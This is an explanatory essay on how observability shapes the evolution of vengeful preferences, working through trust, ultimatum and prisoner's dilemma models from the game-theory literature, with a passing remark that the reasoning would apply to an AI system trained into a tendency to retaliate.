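# Observability and the selection of vengeful dispositions in people and AI systems

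## Revenge, material payoffs and what an opponent can see

Revenge is harm that someone does, at a loss to themselves, to a person who has wronged them. It is common but hard to explain by self-interest, because the injury has already happened and retaliating usually adds a further loss of money, time or safety. Yet *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data in which people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that happen only once.

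In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the usual explanation for vengefulness is deterrence. Someone who expects retaliation may leave the avenger alone, and an avenger whom everyone leaves alone never bears the losses of taking revenge. Deterrence works only on people who expect retaliation before they act, so the value of a vengeful temper depends on how well others can detect it. The same would be true of an AI system whose training had left it with a stable tendency to retaliate.

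### A threat that nobody should believe

In *Equilibrium vengeance*, the economists Friedman and Singh (2009) analyze the problem with a small trust game that Güth and Kliemt had used in 1994. Two players meet once. The first, the truster, can opt out, which leaves both players with 0, or trust the second, the partner. A trusted partner can cooperate, which gives each player 1, or defect, which gives the partner 2 and the truster −1. A supplier who ships goods before payment is in roughly the truster's position. If the buyer pays, both gain, but the buyer gains more by keeping both the goods and the money.

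A selfish partner defects, since defecting gives them 2 and cooperating gives them 1. The truster can foresee this and opts out, since opting out gives them 0 and being defected on gives them −1. Both players get 0, although another outcome would have been better for both.

Now suppose the truster has a last move and can respond to a defection by inflicting harm *h* on the partner, losing *ch* in the process. If *c* is 0.5 and the truster threatens to inflict 4 units of harm, the truster would lose 2 by carrying out the threat, and the pair would finish at (−3, −2). A partner who believed the threat would cooperate, because cooperating gives the partner 1 and defecting would give −2.

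But a purely self-interested truster would not carry out the threat. Once the partner has defected, the truster gets −1 by stopping and −3 by retaliating, and so stops. A partner who knows the truster is selfish can work this out in advance and will ignore the threat.

Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, does not rule out threats that a player would not carry out. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose the truster trusts and plans to inflict 4 units of harm after any defection, and the partner cooperates. The partner would lose by defecting, and the truster would lose by opting out. Dropping the plan to punish would gain the truster nothing, because the partner cooperates and the punishment is never used. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the truster would not punish if the partner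 defected.

Subgame perfection removes such cases. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that starts at some decision and runs to the end, including parts that the players never reach. Every threatened action must therefore be worth carrying out if the moment came. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 and explained in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that it was meant to rule out strategies that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in subgames that play does not reach. In the trust game, the test works backwards from the end. A selfish truster would not punish a defection, so the partner would defect if trusted, and the truster therefore opts out, just as they would without the power to punish.

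### Adding a taste for revenge

The result would change if the truster wanted to punish. Describing such a person requires distinguishing material payoff, which is what an agent actually gains or loses, from utility, which is the quantity the agent acts as if it is maximising. The two are the same for a selfish agent but can differ greatly for an angry one.

Friedman and Singh add one term to the truster's utility. If the partner defects, and only then, the truster gets extra utility of *v* ln *h* from inflicting harm *h*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *v* measures how strongly the truster craves revenge. The extra term brings no material benefit at all. After a defection the truster's utility is therefore

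U = −1 − *ch* + *v* ln *h*.

The first two terms, the loss from the betrayal and the cost of punishing, are material. Differentiating with respect to *h* and setting the result to zero gives −*c* + *v*/*h* = 0, so the truster's preferred harm is *h* = *v*/*c*. (The second derivative, −*v*/*h*², is negative, so this is a maximum.) Inflicting that much harm costs the truster *c* times *v*/*c*, which is *v*, so the parameter for temperament also equals the material cost of acting on it.

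With *v* = 2 and *c* still 0.5, the truster chooses 4 units of harm and gives up 2 units of material payoff to inflict them, so defection leaves the pair with (−3, −2). The selfish truster's empty threat would produce the same payoffs if carried out, but this truster will act on it. Doing so maximizes the truster's utility, at −3 + 2 ln 4, or about −0.23. Inflicting only 1 unit of harm would raise the truster's material payoff to −1.5 but lower its utility, also to −1.5.

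The partner, who has no taste for revenge, expects 2 − *v*/*c* from defecting and 1 from cooperating. Cooperation is better when *v* exceeds *c*, because the expected harm, *v*/*c*, is then greater than the one unit the partner would gain by defecting. This is the deterrence condition. When harm is easy to inflict, so that *c* is low, a mild temper is enough. With *c* at 0.5, four trusters of different temper fare as follows, provided that the partner anticipates each of them correctly.

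| Taste for revenge, *v* | Harm after a defection, *v*/*c* | Payoffs after a defection (truster, partner) | Partner's better choice | Outcome of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (−1, 2) | Defect | Truster opts out: (0, 0) |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | (−1.4, 1.2) | Defect | Truster opts out: (0, 0) |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | (−1.6, 0.8) | Cooperate | Truster trusts: (1, 1) |
| 2 | 4 | (−3, −2) | Cooperate | Truster trusts: (1, 1) |

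The truster gets the whole gain from cooperation if their taste for revenge exceeds *c*, and gains nothing if it is below *c*. The trusters in the last two rows never lose any payoff by taking revenge, because their partners never give them a reason to.

Subgame perfection also rules out an equilibrium in those two rows. With *v* = 2 there is still a Nash equilibrium in which the truster opts out because the partner plans to defect. But a partner who received trust would earn −2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so this time the partner's plan is not credible. The only subgame-perfect outcome is (1, 1).

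Friedman and Singh use the logarithm for convenience, and need only that the harm and its cost both rise with *v* and can become large enough. One odd result is that any truster with *v* above zero inflicts at least a little harm, because the logarithm falls without limit as *h* approaches zero. A more serious simplification is that the game ends with the truster's retaliation. The partner cannot hit back, so the model leaves out feuds, which account for much of the cost of revenge in real life.

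### What counts as vengefulness

Vengefulness is a disposition to give up material payoff to harm someone who has wronged you, with no later material gain from doing so. A disposition (or preference type) is a stable tendency to act as if maximising some utility function, which may differ from material payoff. This definition is narrower than everyday usage and excludes two kinds of behaviour that can look the same to an observer.

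Punishment can be an investment. When the same people meet repeatedly, a selfish player with no taste for revenge may still punish a cheat to secure better treatment in later rounds. *Negative Reciprocity* (Friedman and Singh, 2003) shows when this works in a version of the game where both players choose at once. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, cheating a cooperator gives 2, being cheated gives −1, and mutual defection gives 0. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, and it is low if the two are unlikely to meet again. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), while cheating once and meeting defection ever after is worth 2. The threat to stop cooperating therefore keeps selfish players cooperating if δ is above 0.5, provided that they can detect and identify cheats.

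Economists tend to explain revenge first as an investment in future good behaviour. Friedman and Singh (2004) acknowledge this in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* but find the explanation incomplete. People often take revenge on strangers in one-off encounters, where δ, the weight on future payoffs, is far too small to justify it, and they often let a culprit off after a sincere apology, where the repeated-game strategy calls for punishment. The models also leave out the strong emotions that go with revenge. In a village or an office, an observer may be unable to tell whether an avenger wants satisfaction or future good behaviour, because revenge brings both. The observer could tell these motives apart in a last meeting that no third party will hear about, because someone who treats revenge only as an investment would walk away, while a vengeful person would still accept a loss to do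 harm.

The other exclusion is spite, which needs no provocation. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, models a spiteful person as someone who subtracts half of the other party's payoff from their own. In her example, two self-interested people fishing a shared lake would each settle on an effort of 4. A spiteful person fishes at about 4.52 against a self-interested neighbour who has done nothing wrong.

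In the trust game, the threat of harm deters defection only if the partner can avoid the harm by cooperating. Suppose a truster inflicts 4 units of harm whatever the partner does. The partner then gets −2 from defecting and −3 from cooperating, and so still prefers to defect.

### How a disposition spreads

So far *v* has been taken as given. Before anyone had a method for studying whether people would come to have a high *v*, several economists had partial answers. Thomas Schelling saw that limiting one's own freedom can be an advantage in bargaining. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, illustrate this with a house seller whose rage is so uncontrolled that a low offer will plainly end the talks. Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, argued that emotions can make threats and promises credible. Frank (1987), in *If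 Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which tastes emerge because they bind people to actions that will later look unattractive, and his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* extended the case to love, sympathy, jealousy and rage. Güth and Yaari supplied the method in 1992, with a first example in which players who know each other's preferences come to favour reciprocity.

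Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the method's name, the indirect evolutionary approach, to a 1998 paper by Güth and Kliemt. In older evolutionary game theory, each individual inherits a fixed strategy and plays it. In the indirect approach, individuals inherit preferences and choose their actions based on them. Dispositions determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and material payoffs determine which dispositions spread.

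Behaviour adjusts faster than dispositions change. On the fast timescale, people's dispositions are fixed, and they adjust what they do until their behaviour settles into an equilibrium, given what they want. On the slow timescale, the mix of dispositions shifts towards whichever type earns more. To test a disposition, the theorist imagines a population in which everyone has it, introduces a few individuals with a different one, lets behaviour settle, and compares average material payoffs. If the newcomers earn more, the original disposition cannot last. Friedman and Singh suggest that in humans the fast adjustment is cultural, through imitation and learning. They suggest that the slow one is also mostly cultural, through family moral codes for instance, with some genetic part such as a capacity for anger.

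This comparison counts only material payoffs, so the satisfaction an avenger takes in a culprit's suffering matters only through its effect on what the avenger does. In the example, a truster who has just punished a defector feels a loss of 0.23 but has suffered a material loss of 3, and only the material loss affects whether the type spreads.

On that ledger revenge looks doomed. Friedman and Singh put the difficulty in one line in their 2003 paper. If a share *s* of the people one meets cooperate, a cooperator with temper *v* earns on average

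W = 2*s* − 1 − *v*(1 − *s*).

If nine in ten people cooperate, a cooperator with no taste for revenge averages 0.8. One with *v* = 2 averages 0.6, because one meeting in ten ends in a reprisal that lowers the avenger's own payoff. As long as there are any culprits, the person with the lower *v* does better, so *v* should drift towards zero.

Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, takes up the same puzzle of why it could be rational to harm someone back when the damage can no longer be prevented, and explains it by the reproductive success of those who do. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about opponents. The formula for W holds *s* fixed, so hot-tempered and placid people meet the same share of cooperators. If opponents can tell them apart, the hot-tempered will meet more cooperators.

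### Observability

Observability is how likely an opponent is to learn one's disposition before choosing an action, and how accurately. Timing matters as much as accuracy. A partner who discovers the truster's vengeful disposition by suffering 4 units of harm has learned it accurately, but too late for it to deter that defection.

Observability is best treated as a scale. At one end, every player knows the other's type exactly, which game theorists call complete information. At the other end, each player's type is private. A partner may then know how common vengeful people are but has to treat every truster alike, so no truster gets better treatment for being vengeful. Alger and Weibull's survey covers only these two extremes, as does much of the theory.

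Friedman and Singh describe the truster's material payoff in the trust game as a step function when the opponent can see *v* perfectly and nobody makes mistakes. The payoff is 0 for any *v* below *c* and 1 for any *v* above it.

Friedman and Singh model partial observability with a single number, the probability *a* that the partner mistakes a vengeful truster for an unvengeful one, or the reverse. The value of *a* ranges from 0, where the partner is always right, to 0.5, where the partner's impression is no better than a coin toss. They show that vengeful and unvengeful people can persist side by side when perception is noisy in this way.

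A single error rate does not show where the partner's information comes from, which might be a face, a record of past behaviour, or the reputation of the truster's group. Friedman and Singh think that group reputation is often the most useful source between strangers, since a person can easily fake the outward signs of a temper and rarely meets the same stranger often enough to build a personal reputation. In their example, a passenger on an Indian train asks a fellow traveller for his last name and his family's village. The answers are harder to disguise than personal details, and they place him in a group whose way of dealing with insults the questioner may already know.

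## When the taste for revenge is visible

In the trust game, a partner who can read tempers without error cooperates with a truster whose *v* exceeds *c*. That truster earns 1, while a meek one opts out and earns 0. The partner gains as much from cooperating as the truster does. A vengeful truster has this advantage even when no one else in the population is vengeful, because the partner responds to each truster's own temper.

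Visibility also removes the difficulty with the formula W = 2*s* − 1 − *v*(1 − *s*), which seemed to rule out revenge. Anyone whose visible *v* exceeds *c* meets only cooperators, so *s* is 1, the last term is zero, and W is 1 however large *v* is. Perfect visibility therefore sets a minimum for a useful taste for revenge but no maximum. A very high *v* would lower W only if someone defected by mistake.

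### Offers to people who refuse bad ones

Güth and Yaari's 1992 example used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a selfish responder would accept any positive offer, but real responders often reject low ones. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, cite pooled figures from three earlier studies in which 43% of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than 52% of offers below a quarter of the sum.

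Huck and Oechssler simplify the game to two possible offers, which makes Güth and Yaari's result easy to work out. The proposer either splits a sum of 2 equally or offers a small amount, say 0.2, and keeps 1.8. A meek responder accepts either offer. A vengeful responder rejects the small one, because the satisfaction of rejecting an unfair offer is worth more to them than 0.2. Güth and Yaari assumed that players recognise each other's preferences. The proposer therefore offers 1 to a vengeful responder, who would reject the small offer and leave the proposer with nothing, but only 0.2 to a meek one.

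If everyone plays once in each role and temper affects only what people do as responders, the totals over the two roles are as follows.

| Share of meek people | Vengeful person's total | Meek person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Half | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Almost none | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The vengeful type earns 0.8 more than the meek type at every stage, so it takes over the population. Yet a wholly vengeful population earns 2 per person, the same as a wholly meek one. In the trust game, a visible taste for revenge creates a gain that would not otherwise exist. Here it only moves money from proposers to responders, so the advantage disappears once everyone has it.

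Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give some evidence that rejecting low offers does bring a benefit of this kind. In rival models, rejecting a low offer is a mistake that loses the responder little. A responder who rejects 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, while the proposer loses 8 if an offer of 2 would have been accepted. Selection therefore acts only weakly against responders who reject, and proposers raise their offers to be safe. But accepting any offer is still the best policy in these models, so the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. Laboratory data do not show this pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen favour models in which people who accept less also receive lower offers, which requires that proposers can find out how low they can go. The data are evidence against models in which rejection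 never benefits the responder, but they do not show how proposers would find out what a responder will accept.

A responder might also reject a low offer out of dislike for inequality, with no wish to punish. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, separate the two motives with a model in which agents know each other's preferences. The agents sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes the dictator game, where the recipient must take whatever the other player gives, and they have the same preferences in both. A dictator who cares about equality gives up money, while one who only wants to repay kindness and unkindness keeps it, because the recipient has done nothing to repay. In their model, agents evolve a strong preference for reciprocity and little interest in equality.

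Human responders seem to have both motives. Berninghaus and colleagues describe an experiment by Falk and others in which proposers could offer either 20% of the sum or one fixed alternative. Responders rejected the 20% offer most often when the alternative was an equal split, and least often when the alternative was to give them nothing. Some rejected it even then, which looks like simple dislike of inequality.

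### How general the advantage is

A taste for revenge is one of many departures from self-interest that can benefit an agent when others can see them. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) consider families of bias indexed by a number, τ, which is zero for an agent who maximises only material payoff. In one family, a positive τ means altruism and a negative τ means spite. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some non-zero degree of the bias raises its owner's material payoff if opponents can observe it. No process that favours higher payoffs will then leave a population made up only of payoff-maximisers.

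The proof compares two effects. Let *x* be a player's own action, *y* the opponent's action and π the player's material payoff. A small change in the player's bias alters π at the rate

dπ/dτ = (∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/dτ) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/dτ).

The first term is the effect of the change in the player's own behaviour. An unbiased player has already chosen the best *x*, so ∂π/∂*x* is zero and the term disappears. The second term comes from the opponent's reaction, and Heifetz and colleagues show that it is zero only in exceptional games. A slight bias therefore has almost no direct effect on the player's payoff, but it nearly always changes what the opponent does. If that change is unfavourable, a slight bias in the other direction will help.

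One of their examples fits two firms whose products partly compete. With illustrative numbers, a firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns (10 − 0.5*y* − *x*)*x*. Two unbiased firms both produce 4 and earn 16. If one firm overrates the return on each unit by 0.5, it produces about 4.27, and its rival, seeing this, cuts back to about 3.93. The overconfident firm earns about 16.07. It would have earned about 15.93 if the rival had stayed at 4, so the whole gain comes from the rival cutting back. Overrating the return by 2 would lower the firm's earnings to about 15.54.

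But the rival can become overconfident too. Each bias spreads because it raises its own firm's profit. If both evolve, they settle at about 0.53, where each firm earns roughly 15.5, less than if neither were biased.

The theorem gives only limited support to vengefulness. It doesn't specify the direction of bias, so selection may favour spite in one game and altruism in another. It also relies on small adjustments, and so on games in which actions vary continuously. Heifetz and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable for games with a finite list of actions. The partner in the trust game has such a list, and the partner's choice changes only when *v* passes *c*, so a slight taste for revenge gains the truster nothing. The case for revenge in the trust game therefore rests on analysing that game directly.

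### When any preference can arise

The overconfident firms could both do better. If each produced about 3.33, each would earn about 16.7. They do not get there because the model allows only one kind of bias to compete. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, remove that restriction for symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, letting nature try every possible preference over outcomes. They find that when players observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which means that no other strategy would give both players more if both adopted it. They also show that an efficient outcome is stable if it is a strict equilibrium in material payoffs, so that anyone who deviated alone would lose. (If nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs.)

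The prisoner's dilemma shows why inefficient outcomes cannot last. With the payoffs from the repeated game described earlier, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player earns −1. If both players cooperate with probability *q*, each earns *q* on average, so the efficient outcome is for both to cooperate for certain.

In a population of selfish people, everyone defects and gets 0. A few newcomers then arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so they are willing to take any action. When a newcomer meets a selfish person, both defect and get 0. When two newcomers meet, they recognise each other, cooperate and get 1 each. If newcomers are 1% of the population, they average 0.01 and the others average 0. This gap grows as the newcomers spread. Such newcomers can invade any population with an inefficient outcome,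 because their indifference lets them copy the incumbents' behaviour when they meet one and reach a better outcome with each other.

This is the "secret handshake", a metaphor that Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, trace to a 1990 paper by Robson. In Robson's story only the newcomers notice the signal, whereas in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's setting the incumbents can see that a newcomer is different. They do not react because they care only about outcomes, and the newcomer's defection gives them no reason to stop defecting.

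Efficient outcomes are vulnerable in a different way. Unconditional cooperators earn 1 from one another, but a selfish entrant earns 2 from each of them, so a lasting population must refuse to cooperate with such entrants. Suppose its members cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least 80% of the time. An entrant who cooperates exactly 80% of the time then earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 from each member, while the members earn 1 from one another. An entrant can exploit any threshold below 100% in the same way. The surviving type therefore cooperates only with opponents who are certain to cooperate, and an entrant who cooperates 99% of the time meets defection and earns −0.99.

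A type that defects against defectors is strict but not vengeful. It gives up nothing by refusing to cooperate, since defecting against a defector earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, withdrawing cooperation is enough to protect the efficient outcome without a taste for costly harm.

The trust game gives the truster no such easy remedy, because the partner has already taken the 2 by the time the truster learns of a defection. Cooperation yields a total of 2, betrayal 1 and opting out 0, so here a visible readiness to retaliate supports the efficient outcome. Dekel and colleagues' theorem applies to the trust game only by analogy, since truster and partner have different choices. Even by analogy, it does not favor revenge in particular, because a partner who visibly hated cheating would also be trustworthy, and a meek truster could deal with that partner just as profitably.

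Visibility thus favours revenge where revenge supports efficient play and no disposition that sacrifices less payoff would do the same. If avengers regularly retaliated instead of only threatening to, they would reduce total payoffs, and newcomers who spared each other could displace them. In the ultimatum game, the equal split and the greedy split are equally efficient because both distribute the whole sum. Visible revenge spreads there because it wins its owner a larger share.

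The efficiency result may not hold if some preferences cannot arise. Berninghaus and colleagues argue that allowing all preferences amounts to letting people have a separate morality for each situation, tailored to its payoffs. They think people have a limited set of norms and emotions that they apply to broad kinds of situations. If so, the newcomer with exactly the right indifference may never appear, and a population can remain stuck with a visible but wasteful taste for revenge.

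### Preferences about the other person's type

Herold and Kuzmics instead enlarge the set of preferences. They keep Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model almost intact but let a person's preferences depend on whom they are facing, so that someone may treat a kind person and a spiteful person differently after the same act. The model then no longer predicts that outcomes will be efficient.

When types are visible, incumbents can respond to the newcomers' handshake. Consider a prisoner's dilemma population whose members cooperate with one another only 30% of the time and earn 0.3 each. Their preferences towards one another make that mixture an equilibrium. When they meet anyone of another type, they want only to minimise that person's material payoff, so they defect, and the newcomer gets at most 0. If newcomers are 1% of the population and cooperate perfectly with each other, they average at most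 0.01, while the incumbents average at least 0.297. The newcomers disappear and the inefficient outcome persists.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 0. Herold and Kuzmics prove more generally that any outcome, efficient or not, is stable if both players use the same strategy, both earn more than the minmax, and players recognise one another's types with a probability close enough to 1. Knowing that types are observable therefore barely helps to predict behaviour when preferences can depend on the other player's type.

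They also argue that types who ignore whom they are facing are fragile in many games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a population that has reached the efficient outcome, near-copies could gradually replace some members. These copies would behave as the originals do towards everyone now present, but would do anything to benefit one particular type that does not yet exist. The copies earn the same as the originals, so they could become common by chance. If the favoured type then arrived, it could defect against the copies who cooperated with it and earn close to 2, while everyone else earned close to 1.

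Like vengefulness, hostility of this kind can lower the material payoff of the person who inflicts it, but it is not vengefulness as defined here because it falls on outsiders who have done no harm. The loss hardly matters while outsiders are rare. Incumbents also do not always need to identify the outsider's type. In the prisoner's dilemma, they need only know that the other person is not one of them, which is much easier to learn than a stranger's temper.

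The experiment with the 20% offers suggests that people care about more than outcomes. But a responder who is angrier when the proposer passed over a fair split is reacting to something the proposer did. The full range of stable outcomes depends on a much stronger assumption, that people will punish a harmless stranger for belonging to the wrong type.

### If people can choose their partners

All these models pair people at random, or at least don't let them choose their partners. Outside the models, someone who sees a violent temper may walk away, so a visibly vengeful person could end up with nobody to deal with.

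The worry that partners will avoid vengeful people has little force in the trust game. A selfish partner earns 1 from a vengeful truster and 0 from a meek one, who opts out, so the partner has reason to seek out the vengeful one. The only truster the partner would prefer is one who trusts blindly and never retaliates, and such a person would lose 1 in every meeting. The worry is serious in the ultimatum game, where proposers earn 1.8 from a meek responder and 1 from a vengeful one. If meek responders are plentiful, proposers will choose them, and the vengeful responder will earn nothing while each meek one earns 0.2. The vengeful do well only if there are too few meek responders for all the proposers.

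In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) model agents who see each other's types, pair up and agree on how to play. An arrangement is stable if neither member of a pair wants to break the agreement and no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners. Evolution then selects types by the material payoffs they earn.

Purely selfish agents can fail by settling into wasteful play, and agents who care only about the pair's total can fail by accepting bad terms from those who exploit them. Wang and Wu identify two classes of preference that always earn at least as much as any rival. One values its own payoff, but only when the pair achieves the highest possible total, and the other cares about the total, but only when dealing with its own type. If the highest total is *m* and members of the first class were getting less than *m*/2, two of them could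 leave their partners, pair up and share *m* equally, for instance by taking turns in the better role. They must therefore get at least *m*/2, and since no pair can produce more than *m*, no rival type can average more than *m*/2.

Wang and Wu also show that a type loses out if, among the agreements its members could keep, the one they like best wastes material payoff. None of the types they model is vengeful, but the condition has some bearing on revenge. Vengeful agents who reach *m* together and never use their threat do not lose out in this way, but agents who would rather quarrel and punish each other do.

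The model does not show whether people shun the vengeful, because everyone in it must play. Wang and Wu note that their analysis extends to agents who can stay unmatched, but only if staying unmatched is worse than the worst possible match. The trust game does not meet that condition, because the truster gets 0 by opting out and −1 if betrayed.

An avenger's own tastes also affect partner choice, since agents choose partners to maximise utility. With *c* at 0.5, a truster with *v* = 4 who is betrayed inflicts 8 units of harm and finishes with a material payoff of −5. Their utility is −5 + 4 ln 8, or about 3.3, compared with 1 from cooperation. This truster would therefore choose a partner certain to cheat over an honest one.

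## When nobody can see it

When others cannot see whether a truster is vengeful or meek, they treat both types the same. This is the assumption behind the formula for W. Any loss that comes with the taste for revenge, however small, then puts vengeful trusters at a disadvantage.

### Everyone faces the same opponents

In a large population whose members meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences, everyone faces the same mixture of behaviour, *y*. Someone who responds with *x* gets a material payoff of π(*x*, *y*). A selfish person with a correct idea of *y* chooses the *x* that maximises this payoff, so nobody can earn more. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, uses this to explain why unselfish preferences succeed in earlier models only if others can observe them.

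Three papers prove formal versions of the argument. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) prove that when types are hidden, self-interested preferences are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning they recover from a small invasion by other types. In a large set of environments they are also globally stable, meaning they prevail from much more distant starting points. Both results require society to divide into many subgroups for play.

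Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, conclude that when selection acts on the material payoffs of what people do, the distribution of aggregate play (how often the population as a whole takes each action) must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reach the same conclusion for symmetric two-player games and add the partial converse that every strict Nash equilibrium is stable.

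To see why other outcomes fail, suppose that aggregate play *y* is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some action *b* earns more against *y* than *y* earns against itself, so π(*b*, *y*) > π(*y*, *y*). Add a few newcomers who like *b* so much that they always choose it. They are too few to change aggregate play much, so they earn about π(*b*, *y*) while the incumbents average about π(*y*, *y*). The incumbents may detest people who choose *b*, but they cannot identify them, so any harsher policy would mostly hurt other incumbents.

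In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators who cannot recognise selfish entrants must cooperate with everyone or with no one. If 1% of a cooperative population is selfish, a selfish member averages 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and a cooperator averages 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Universal defection is a strict equilibrium. A 1% minority of cooperators would average −0.99 + 0.01 = −0.98, while the defectors would average 0.02. The secret handshake cannot help these cooperators, because it depends on newcomers recognising each other.

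Dekel and colleagues found that strict equilibria can lose their stability if players sometimes receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences, however rarely it arrives. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) discusses this result and shows that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often players receive it.

The guarantee for strict equilibria does not apply to the trust game, because neither of its main outcomes is strict. When trusters opt out, partners never have to act, so one who plans to cooperate does as well as one who plans to defect. When trusters trust and partners cooperate out of fear, a truster who drops the plan to punish loses nothing. For games with different roles, *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) reports that if people take either role at random, a strategy can resist every rare alternative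 only if the corresponding pair of role strategies is a strict equilibrium. What happens to hidden revenge therefore depends on details that these theorems leave out, especially mistakes.

### The trust game without a signal

In Friedman and Singh's trust game, a player does the opposite of what they intend with probability *e*, the tremble rate. For example, a truster who means to opt out may twist an ankle and end up depending on the partner, and a partner who means to cooperate may oversleep. Here *e* is 0.05, with *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 for the vengeful trusters as before.

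Suppose that every truster means to trust and every partner means to cooperate. A truster actually trusts 95% of the time, and the partner then cooperates 95% of the time. A meek truster gets 1 from cooperation and −1 from an accidental defection, so they average

0.95 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1) = 0.855.

A vengeful truster finishes an accidental defection with −3, after spending 2 on retaliation, and averages

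0.95 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3) = 0.760.

Friedman and Singh report both figures. The gap is (1 − *e*)*ev*, or 0.095, and consists entirely of the payoff lost by punishing people who defected by accident. The vengeful get nothing in return, because partners cooperate with everyone.

The share of vengeful trusters therefore falls. Partners keep cooperating only while defection is worse for them on average. A cooperating partner gets 1. If a fraction *s* of trusters are vengeful, a defecting partner gets 2 − 4*s* on average, because a vengeful truster inflicts 4 units of harm. Cooperation is better when *s* is above 25%. Friedman and Singh do not state this figure, but it follows from their formulas, which give a threshold of *c*/*v* once the partner's impression of the truster is no better than a coin toss.

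| Vengeful share of trusters | Partner's expected payoff from defecting | Partner's better choice | Vengeful truster's average | Meek truster's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.2 | Cooperate | 0.760 | 0.855 |
| 50% | 0 | Cooperate | 0.760 | 0.855 |
| 30% | 0.8 | Cooperate | 0.760 | 0.855 |
| 20% | 1.2 | Defect | −0.140 | −0.045 |

If types multiply in proportion to their payoffs, the ratio of vengeful to meek trusters falls by a ninth each generation. A population that started at 80% vengeful would fall below the 25% threshold in the 22nd generation. Partners would then intend to defect and trusters would intend to opt out, so trust would occur only by mistake. The vengeful still do worse than the meek, because they punish partners who betray this accidental trust, so selection eliminates them. A few vengeful newcomers to a meek population would also die out, since they would average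 −0.140 against −0.045 for the meek.

Deterrence now requires the population's average *v* to be above *c*, and one person in a large population hardly affects that average. Deterrence therefore becomes a public good. Each vengeful truster bears part of the burden of providing it, while the meek benefit without bearing any.

A milder temper would not solve the problem. Trusters with *v* = 0.6 would do only about 0.03 worse than the meek, but they would have to make up more than 83% of the population to deter defection. The vengeful type also would not stay at any given strength, because someone with *v* = 1.9 is treated the same as someone with *v* = 2 and loses slightly less with each reprisal.

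### What the theorems leave open

When preferences are hidden, Ely and Yilankaya's theorem and Dekel and colleagues' theorem constrain outcomes, and very different preferences can produce the same outcome. Among people who all defect in the prisoner's dilemma, some may be selfish, others may enjoy defecting, and others may be indifferent and happen to defect. They all get 0, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. People often summarise these results too broadly, as showing that hidden preferences revert to self-interest. Alger and Weibull (2012) write in the introduction to *Homo Moralis* that with random matching and private preferences, evolution "leads to the self-interested homo oeconomicus", but later in the same introduction they describe Dekel and colleagues' result accurately, as a statement about which behaviour can last.

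Ok and Vega-Redondo's theorem concerns preferences, but their model has a continuous range of actions and strictly concave payoffs. In that model, an unusual preference will generally change what an individual does and so lower its payoff, whereas a taste for revenge can go unused as long as nobody wrongs the individual who has it.

Suppose nobody in the trust game ever makes a mistake. While more than 25% of trusters are vengeful, partners cooperate, no one retaliates, and every truster gets 1, vengeful or not. Payoffs then favor neither type, so the vengeful share can drift up or down by chance. If it falls below 25%, partners stop cooperating and trusters opt out. The vengeful are still at no disadvantage, because a truster who opts out has nothing to avenge, so their share could in principle drift up again.

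The cooperative outcome meets the theorems' condition because it is a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. A population in which half the trusters are vengeful behaves, as a whole, like a single truster who trusts and who would inflict 4 units of harm after half of all defections. A partner therefore expects 0 from defecting, and no truster could gain by changing plans. As before, a Nash equilibrium can include threats that aren't credible, as long as nobody tests them.

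Mistakes test threats of punishment, because anyone who carries out a threat after a mistaken defection lowers their own payoff. Ely and Yilankaya show that weak additional assumptions about the evolutionary process narrow the possible outcomes to Selten's perfect equilibria, whose strategies remain best replies when players occasionally take every available action by mistake. Costly punishment of defectors does not meet this condition.

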